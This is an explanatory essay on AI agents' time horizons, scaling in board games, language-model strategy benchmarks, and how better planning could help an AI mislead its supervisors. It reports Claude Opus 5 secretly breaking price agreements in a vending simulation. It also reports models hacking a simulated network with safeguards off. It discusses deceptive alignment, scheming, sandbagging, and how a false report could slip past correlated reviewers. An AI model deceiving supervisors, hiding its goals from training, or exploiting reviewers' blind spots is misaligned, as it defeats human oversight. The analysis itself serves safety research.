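Kinniment and colleagues also tested tasks that depend more on judgement and are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested. Models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

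Training may explain part of the difference, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring each attempt. A program can check code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Planning far ahead often involves choices of that kind, so a long time horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that a model can make those choices well.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where the agents' performance remained uneven. But the agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents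 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam takes the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time and compares an extrapolation from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This is close to METR's measured 50% horizon, but the two are different quantities. Naam calculates that the extrapolated length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which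 implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared matching models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Part of this gap may arise because OpenAI's figures are for its own researchers, who know their projects, while METR times people without that background. If outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale.

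Another objection, which Naam lists among the responses to the article, is that some tasks may be impossible. Even a small share of impossible tasks could greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. With the curve used in the table of example tasks, this would cut the 80% horizon by four-fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third.

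OpenAI's figures fit that pattern. An agent that completes 46% of two- to four-hour tasks probably has a 50% horizon of about two hours. That is ten times its 80% horizon, compared with five times in METR's figures. In everyday work, agents evidently fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, which might include vague instructions, missing information and impossible requests.

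### What agents gain from working longer

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed, tests how much agents benefit from extra running time, which METR's horizon doesn't measure. Its 134 tasks cover areas such as software, scientific research, formal mathematics and games. By the group's records, the tasks take human experts an average of 57 hours, and up to 320. Agents in the main experiment had 12 hours, during which they could test their work and submit it to a separate judge for feedback.

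The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task. Progress on a single task was often irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. The average across all tasks followed a smooth curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. Suppose t_mid is two hours and β is 1. The agent reaches 86% of its maximum after 12 hours and 92% after 24, so doubling the running time adds relatively little.

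The curve fitted each model's average with an R² of at least 0.997. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it accurately predicted the rest. Such a close fit is partly to be expected, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over so many tasks smooths out most irregularities. Three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well.

*EdgeBench* gives clearer evidence about the effect of compute used during a task than a comparison of releases can, because it keeps the model the same and increases the running time. One continuous run worked better than several fresh starts, so the benefit didn't come only from having more attempts, and the agents must have used what they had learned earlier in the run.

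The researchers also report that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months in models released since September 2025. Like METR's trend, this finding is based on comparing different models, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

### Why a line across releases can't isolate size

If each new model had twice as many parameters as the last, twice as much reinforcement learning and twice the time horizon, the chart would look the same whether size caused all of the growth in time horizon, half of it or none.

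The software used to run a model can also affect its score. When METR moved its original tasks to a new evaluation system, the estimated horizon of the same GPT-4o model fell from 9 minutes to 6.

OpenAI's releases come close to a useful comparison between models that had similar pretraining but different training afterwards. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives the relevant figures from Kaplan's post. They include scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

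| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 were far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower.

On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 5 minutes and o3 had one of 119 minutes, a more than twentyfold increase with hardly any change in pretraining loss. Better pretraining is therefore unlikely to explain much of the increase. Reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and better use of tools are more plausible causes. The first two use more compute, so the increase may still be an effect of scaling, but not of scaling the network's parameters or pretraining data.

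Since the start of 2026, the mismatch has reversed. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster than it did between 2022 and 2025, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. To explain this, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The hypothesis appeared in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

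### Compute, better methods and AI research by AI

Recent gains haven't depended on ever-larger training runs. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get the same performance from less compute.

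Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of such progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used a statistical model to place AI models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models had taken different tests. From this, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling about sixfold a year.

If developers also increased training compute fourfold each year, the combined effect would be like a 24-fold increase in compute a year. Better methods would account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If training compute stayed the same, better methods would account for all the growth.

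Better methods and greater scale are hard to separate completely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many improvements depend on methods that only emerge at larger scales. Figures for a single training run also leave out compute that developers use for experiments and generating training data. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

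The expansion of reinforcement learning probably explains some of the faster growth since 2024, because METR's trend mostly measures tasks whose results can be checked, and these suit reinforcement learning. But it didn't cause a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting horizons of about eight hours by August 2025. By then, the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days to 135, but GPT-5's horizon was still under four hours.

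AI systems that help with AI research may now be contributing as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential information to examine this. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI doing AI research probably caused most of this acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

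This explanation is compatible with the others, since AI researchers could lengthen time horizons by improving training methods. Davidson adds that some of the acceleration may have come from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

### Long tasks with short plans

An agent can finish much longer tasks just by making slightly fewer errors per step, so a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean it plans further ahead. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons up to early 2025 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

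Many long tasks also consist of short, fairly independent parts. Checking a year's invoices against deliveries might take a person eight hours, but an agent can check each month separately. Programming often involves repeated rounds of changing code, running a test and fixing whatever broke. Each round may require a plan of only a few steps, even if the whole job takes days.

The agents in *EdgeBench* could work in much the same way, since they received feedback throughout each run. They improved over 12 hours, which shows that they could learn from results, but they didn't have to predict all of them.

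Researchers could test whether models are planning further ahead by comparing their performance on tasks that take people the same time but differ in how soon mistakes become visible. An agent that relies on trial and error should do much worse when it must commit to decisions long before seeing the results, as is often the case in long strategy games.

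## Strategy against opponents and over long games

Researchers have varied only the size of board-game networks and found that larger ones generally play better. The evidence for language models is weaker and less encouraging. They lose most long strategy games, and on one test of foresight, a small model trained on game outcomes did far better than much newer general-purpose models.

### How a network and a search choose a move

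The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level at both. It combines a neural network with a search. In one forward pass, the network takes in a position and produces an estimate of who will win and a probability for each possible move, which reflects how promising the move looks.

The search then follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the search uses that estimate to update its value for every move along the line. After a set number of these simulations, the program normally plays the move it tried most often.

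Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a piece and 10% to a quiet defensive move. The search explores the capture first and finds that the opponent has a strong reply. This lowers the capture's estimated value, so the search spends more simulations on the quiet move and ends up choosing it.

The network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner. A better network guides the search better, and the stronger search produces better games to learn from.

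The search uses the exact rules of the game, so AlphaZero doesn't have to learn what its moves do. A larger network can only improve the estimates of which moves are worth searching and which positions are winning. These experiments therefore test how scale affects strategy when the simulator is perfect, and an agent running a shop can't count on having a perfect simulator.

### Trading training for search in Hex

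In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, which are also used for human chess players. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score is

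1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Between the level of random play and the level of perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points. By this formula, a player with ten times its opponent's training compute wins about 95% of games, and one with twice as much wins about 70%. Strength rose smoothly, with no sudden jump that might have suggested the networks had discovered a key idea.

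Each one-cell increase in board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took about 2,400 times as much compute as a 5×5 board.

Jones also found that on the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well while searching about a fifteenth as many positions per move, down to a minimum of one. For example, a player that had needed to examine 450 positions per move would then need only about 30.

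Jones had expected compute to be much less useful during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. One explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

Training compute in this experiment combined network depth, network width and training length, so the results don't show how much parameter count contributed by itself.

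### The effect of parameter count

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) isolated the effect of parameter count in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, players try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The researchers varied the network's width from 4 to 256 neurons, trained every network for the same number of steps, and repeated each training run six times.

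Playing strength rose as a power of the number of parameters. If two players have N₁ and N₂ parameters, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + (N₂ / N₁)^α)

The exponent α was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent would therefore score about 65%, and one with ten times as many about 88%. The trend held until the networks approached perfect play. Larger networks also played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions.

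When the researchers limited training compute instead and chose the best network size for each budget, the exponent was 0.55 in both games. A player trained with ten times as much compute then had an expected score of 78% against one trained with the original budget. The best way to use the extra compute was to make the network about four times larger and use the rest to train it for longer.

This is unusually clean evidence that size alone can improve strategic play. But both games are small enough for conventional programs to play perfectly or nearly perfectly, and players can always see the full state of the game.

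Neumann and Gros also compared the networks' judgements with correct answers from a game-solving program. The average error in both their move probabilities and their estimates of who would win was a poor predictor of how playing strength would increase with size. Singh found something similar in navigation, where the world model with the lowest one-step error did badly at reaching distant goals.

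### Games in which larger networks play worse

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on two other games, Checkers and Oware. Oware is a board game in which players move and capture seeds. In both games, strength rose with parameter count at first, then fell as the networks became larger still. Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so these networks hadn't reached perfect play.

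The likely cause is how often each position comes up. In Connect Four, every game starts from the same position and then branches out, so early positions are common in the training data and late ones are rare. The networks become most accurate on the most common positions, even though those are the hardest for a conventional program to solve. This accuracy helps the networks because early moves shape the whole game.

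Games of Checkers and Oware also branch out, but then converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are very common. The largest networks became more accurate on these endings and less accurate on early positions that mattered more. Neumann and Gros suggest that this explains the decline, but don't claim to have proved it.

The same study complicates the researchers' earlier finding about error. In Connect Four, larger networks judged positions more accurately, and the researchers describe lower error as directly related to better play. Both findings can be true if error falls as networks improve but the size of the fall doesn't indicate how much stronger they have become. Average error also doesn't show whether the improvement came in the opening or in endings where the winner is already decided.

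Huang and colleagues argued that larger language models learn rarer patterns because they have capacity left after learning the common ones. The results from Checkers and Oware suggest that extra capacity can also go to patterns that are common but unimportant.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

AlphaZero looks ahead through an explicit search, one position at a time, but a chess network can also look ahead to some extent internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its search. Leela is a leading chess program built on the same principles as AlphaZero.

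The researchers found that the network represents good future moves and uses them to choose its next one. In some positions, altering the network's activity at the square of a future move disrupted its choice far more than altering it at most other squares. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

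This resembles what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning in language models, where a representation of a later word affects the words before it. The chess result shows that a network can learn to look ahead in a single forward pass when its training rewards good moves, but not whether larger chess networks look further ahead.

### Language models in Civilization

A language model playing a game such as Civilization VI has no search program that knows the rules, and it hasn't practised by playing millions of games against itself. Over more than 300 turns, players build cities, research technologies, negotiate and fight, and much of the map is hidden.

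*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 against the game's built-in opponents. The models won only 3 of 23 games, all through scientific progress in the easier of two scenarios.

There were too few games to rank the models, and Kimi played only one. Even with all the models combined, 3 wins in 23 games is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 3% to 34%. A full game costs $31 to $229 in model fees, so larger samples are expensive.

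In these games, each agent kept a diary of what it intended to do over the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues checked 142 of these commitments, giving full credit if the agent carried one out within ten turns and half credit if it carried one out in part. The three models with enough data scored between 48% and 66%.

Allowing twenty turns instead of ten raised the combined score only from 58% to 63%, so most of the missing actions weren't just late. The agents may have had good reason to abandon some plans, such as an enemy's arrival, but the scoring can't distinguish these from plans they neglected. The instructions also required the agents to write plans, so they may have written some they wouldn't otherwise have made.

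The agents also paid little attention to their rivals. A person playing the game sees scores and warnings on the screen, but these agents saw only the information they requested. Their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns.

In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of these games, the agents did not check during the last 20 turns. In the other twelve they did check and still lost, so paying more attention might not have been enough.

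Changing how an agent is organised can improve its play without changing the model. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents playing Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. It argues that a model that plans everything at once overreacts to urgent events, such as an approaching army, and neglects granaries and markets, whose benefits come slowly. The paper's system makes separate plans for areas such as cities, research and the military, so a military emergency changes only the military plan. The system had a higher average final score than five other language-model agents, and its clearest advantage was in developing cities.

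### Positions that look better and end worse

Suppose two coffee shops are competing, and the one with more cash at the end of the year wins. The first has $5,000 in the bank but hasn't reordered beans. The second has $3,000 because it has just paid for forty sacks of them. The first shop is ahead today, but it will soon have nothing to sell.

In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) define a scoreboard trap as a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. Traps made up between 8% and 68% of the pairs they examined in eight strategy games. In Freeciv, 26% of pairs were traps overall, falling from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last.

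The researchers measured how a Freeciv position turns out by saving it, having the game's built-in players finish the game from there several times, and averaging the final scores. They counted a pair of positions only if the two averages differed by more than twice the estimated error of that difference, so that luck was unlikely to explain it.

The researchers asked language models which of two positions would end better. They also trained their own judge, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on 10,800 pairs of positions with known outcomes. The table shows the share of trap pairs each model got right; guessing would score 50%. The second column shows results under a version of the rules that the judge was not trained on.

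| Model | Trap pairs, familiar rules | Trap pairs, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, no extra training | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained on real outcomes | 77.5% | 59.2% |

The general-purpose models scored below chance because the researchers selected the traps so that the current score always points to the wrong answer. A player who always trusted the score would get every trap wrong. On ordinary pairs, where the score points to the right answer, the untrained models were right 77% to 82% of the time.

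If 26% of pairs are traps, as in the recorded Freeciv games, the untrained models would be right about 64% to 70% of the time across both kinds of pair. Always choosing the higher score would do slightly better, at 74%. The trained judge, which scored 88% on ordinary pairs, would be right about 85% of the time. Warning the untrained models that scores can mislead barely helped, and the most recent ones still got only 32% to 38% of traps right.

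Training evidently mattered more than general ability here. GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, beat the untrained Qwen model by 8 percentage points on the familiar rules, while training on outcomes improved the Qwen model by more than 50 points. The content of the training also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained two judges on the same pairs. The judge trained on real outcomes got 61% of traps right, while the one trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments got 39% and had largely picked up that model's mistakes.

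But the comparison doesn't show that size is unimportant, because the researchers trained judges of only one size. A larger model might have learned more from the same outcomes. The judge had also seen thousands of examples of how Freeciv's built-in players finish a game, an advantage that has little to do with general foresight. Under the new rules, its lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank from 43 points to 10.

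Recognising a good position was also different from reaching one. Liu and colleagues used the judge to reward an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as it learned to play. With 80 turns left, when traps were common, training with the judge's rewards raised the final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 points for rewards based only on the final score. The advantage disappeared over a full game of 120 turns.

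| How the same 8-billion-parameter model played | Average final score |
|---|---|
| No special training or organisation | 7.4 |
| Organised as in SAGA, without training | 13.2 |
| Trained on the final score | 23.2 |
| Trained on the current score | 23.3 |
| Trained on the judge's predictions | 21.3 |
| Trained on the final score early in the game and the judge later | 23.4 |

In the opening, the judge's predictions had almost no relation to the final score. Each of the four kinds of training roughly tripled the model's score without adding parameters. Training on the current score worked about as well as the best alternative, even though that score is misleading.

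### Running a business against rivals

Vending-Bench, created by the AI testing company Andon Labs, resembles the coffee-shop example. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

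In a competitive version from July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Its balance was less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because competition pushes prices down.

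The models took their rivals' responses into account. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, and broke 11 agreements in all.

Breaking an agreement works only if a rival first believes it, so this is evidence of strategic behaviour, in that the model allowed for how others would act. It is weaker evidence that the deception helped the winner, because the winner also differed from its rivals in other ways and the published results don't compare it with an honest version of the same model. Misleading a competitor in a simulated market also doesn't show that a model would mislead its supervisor.

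### Breaking into a simulated network

The most impressive recent result on a long adversarial task comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether a model could find its own way in. Security specialists had reviewed the design, and the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having no intentionally planted way to break in.

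The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

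The models ran with their safeguards against hacking switched off, and a setup error gave them a head start. The three models are also successive releases, so the jump from no successes to complete success can't be attributed to size.

The absence of an opponent matters more for strategy. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network. The network's defences were strong but fixed, so the models could try something, see whether it worked and try again without anyone responding. In Civilization, rivals keep developing while the agent makes mistakes, and the agent may not recognise a bad decision until dozens of turns later. This difference may help explain why language models can break into a hardened network but still lose most of their Civilization games against a computer opponent, though the models that lost were also older.

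## Why better planning could make supervisors easier to mislead

Better world modelling and planning could give an AI most of the abilities it needs to mislead a supervisor for a long time, but they wouldn't give it a reason to. The argument is mostly theoretical. Its strongest part is that these abilities could make deception harder to detect, because an AI that can predict which checks it will face can avoid the mistakes those checks would catch.

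When Claude Opus 5 broke its price agreements in the vending simulation, each lie only had to work briefly. A lie to a supervisor usually has to hold up for longer. Suppose the coffee agent forgets an order and hides the mistake to keep control of the budget. It reports that the delivery arrived damaged and went back to the supplier. The owner now expects a refund, so the agent has to explain why none has come. The story also fails if the owner phones the supplier or the accountant looks for a return slip at the end of the year.

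### What sustained deception requires

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines sustained deception as a series of signals that keeps someone's beliefs away from the truth in a way that benefits the sender. It argues that an AI deceives only when it has an incentive and the necessary abilities, and something in its situation, such as a gap in supervision, triggers the behaviour. The table divides the incentive and abilities into five requirements.

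| Requirement | In the coffee shop | Do world modelling and planning supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A motive | The agent aims to keep control of the budget | No |
| A model of what the supervisor knows and will check | The owner reads invoices but rarely counts sacks | Yes, if the world model covers people |
| A forecast of what a false report will cause | The owner will expect a refund | Yes |
| Consistency over time | Later accounts have to fit the invented return | Partly, since it also takes reliable execution |
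| Readiness to give up present gains | The agent reports honestly for months to win a bigger budget | Partly, since the agent must also value the later gain |

Most of these abilities are also useful for honest work. An agent that can predict the owner's questions can answer them in advance. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) therefore raises the possibility that models will become better at scheming as they improve at helpful tasks that require long-term planning and execution. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) lists strategic reasoning as a prerequisite for scheming, because an AI needs it to come up with a scheme and make it work.

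Execution matters because an agent that tells a false story has to keep every later report that depends on it consistent. Rare slips add up. An agent that keeps its story straight in 99% of weekly reports has a 59% chance of getting through a year without contradicting itself, compared with 95% for an agent that does so in 99.9% of them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) compares an innocent suspect, who only has to remember the night of the murder, with the murderer, who has to invent details and keep them consistent. A more capable model can do this extra work more reliably.

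Current language models may be weakest at giving up immediate gains for later ones. When general-purpose models compared Freeciv positions in which the current score was misleading, they usually chose the wrong position. An agent with the same weakness might take an immediate benefit even if that revealed what it was hiding from its supervisor. However, judging a Freeciv position is very different from deciding whether to hide something from a supervisor.

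### Cooperating now to gain later

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why an agent with the wrong goal might behave well during training. In its example, an agent moves around a small grid for five rounds, and only the first two are training. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in either training round, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B just once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three rounds.

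An agent that plans only one round ahead goes straight to B and reveals its goal, while one that plans across all five rounds has a reason to hide it. A longer planning horizon can therefore remove the behaviour that would have warned the developers.

The agent also benefits from knowing when training ends. If it couldn't tell the rounds apart, its best strategy would be to go to B at random in more than half of them. It would then reach B about 1.1 times on average, compared with three times if it knew.

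Hubinger and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The agent's goal must extend beyond the next training update. The agent must know that training is selecting for a particular goal and have some idea what that goal is. It must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. A good world model could give the agent what it needs to meet the second and third conditions, but it doesn't determine how far ahead the agent's goal extends.

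Carlsmith's analysis is similar but uses "scheming" more narrowly, to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that schemes in this sense must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period that training rewards, and judge that performing well now will help it gain power. Carlsmith's gut estimate was about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and was trained on varied long tasks using the standard methods of 2023.

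### Twenty reviews of one false report

Suppose a false report faces n reviews, and each independently has a chance q of exposing an inconsistency. The chance that at least one review exposes it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each review has a 5% chance of catching the false report, the owner has a 64% chance of catching it in 20 reviews. Now suppose that better foresight lets the agent remove most of the inconsistencies, so each review has only a 0.5% chance. Twenty reviews would then catch the report about 10% of the time, and the owner would need about 205 to get back to 64%. The tenfold reduction is an assumption for illustration, but the example shows how a drop of 4.5 percentage points in each review's chance can make even 20 reviews unlikely to catch the report.

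The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent. Reviewers who read the same documents, or AI models that learned from similar text, tend to miss the same things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides, using

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the total above about 2.6.

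All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be reasonable disagreements, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found similarly correlated errors among 21 AI judges of online-shopping data, which together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still did better than any of its members, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge.

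In a simple model, correlations like these make the 20 reviews much less effective. Suppose that all the reviewers share a blind spot that hides seven in eight false reports, and that each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching any other false report. Each review still catches 5% of false reports on average, and the correlation between reviews is 0.37, close to the measured values. But 20 reviews together now catch only 12.5% of false reports instead of 64%, and 200 reviews would catch no more.

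This assumes that the agent doesn't know the reviewers' blind spot. If it could predict which lies the reviewers would miss and tell only those, they would catch none of them. The studies of AI judges measured honest mistakes, so they don't show whether any current model could do this.

Checking for contradictions is similarly limited because it misses false answers that are consistent with each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger or smaller than 72. If both models accept both claims, a supervisor can tell that they share an error without knowing the answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check finds nothing. A carefully planned false report would pass for the same reason.

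### Ability and inclination

An agent that could mislead its supervisor might never try to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, being able to do something, from propensity, a tendency to attempt it. It describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, which is evidence that it can underperform on purpose but not that it would choose to without the instruction.

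A better world model doesn't make an agent more inclined to mislead its supervisors. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can use an accurate world model to pursue any well-defined objective, including the one its owner intended. If an agent cares about keeping honest accounts, being able to plan a year ahead would make it better at keeping them.

However, training models to plan further ahead might also affect their motives. Carlsmith expects models trained on long tasks, such as making money for a company over the next year, to be more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the period for which they are rewarded. Training on shorter tasks might reduce this risk. If Carlsmith is right, the ability to mislead supervisors and the inclination to do so, though distinct, could grow together, because developers would use the same long tasks to improve planning.

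Carlsmith's main reason for concern is a counting argument. Many different long-term goals, such as acquiring money or computing power, would give an AI a reason to perform well in training. Far fewer goals would lead to equally good performance without scheming, so there are more ways for training to produce a schemer than a model that doesn't scheme.

The counting argument has a serious weakness, because the number of possible goals doesn't determine which one training produces. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, yet engineers build cars reliably. Carlsmith notes that even if scheming goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, 100 training updates that each halved the remaining possibilities could offset that ratio. Schemers also have to put effort into deciding when to cooperate, which might hurt their performance and lead training to select against them. However,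 training can't directly penalize deception that its graders miss.

A better world model could also reduce harm by helping an AI understand what people want. For example, a more capable agent told to "keep the shop stocked" is less likely to fill the back room with 400 sacks. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a small network may learn only a rough version of the intended goal because it can't represent the goal accurately, and that more capacity makes this less likely. But they consider the effect of capacity on deceptive alignment unclear.

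They are cautious because an AI can know what people want without adopting it as its own goal. The coffee agent might learn exactly what the owner looks for in an honest report, then use that knowledge to make a false one convincing. Hubinger and colleagues add that an agent may learn about the intended goal faster than training can change the goal it already has. A better understanding of what people want should reduce misunderstandings, but it doesn't rule out deception.

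### How much planning it takes to mislead

Much of what misleads people requires no planning. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model could say the same words because it is completing a familiar pattern, because it learned in training that people reward agreement, or because it is trying to keep the user engaged and chose the claim for that purpose.

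Shi and colleagues call misleading output behavioural deception when it is a side effect of training, and strategic deception when the model selects it to advance an objective. Flattery, invented citations and exaggerated claims about a model's own abilities are usually behavioural. Better planning has little to do with these, so the argument about planning covers only part of the problem. Because a misleading answer may be only a side effect of training, it isn't evidence of strategic deception without a further sign, such as the model misleading people more when doing so better serves its objective.

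Developers may be able to reduce flattery by rewarding accuracy instead of agreement, but a strategic model might respond to the same change by finding a less obvious way to mislead. Shi and colleagues argue that behavioural deception stays within the patterns a model has learned, while strategic deception is limited by the model's ability.

Even strategic deception may need only a simple plan. The coffee agent could leave the missed order out of its report. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, all 50 tests of misleading output looked for invented facts, but only 18% looked for omissions.

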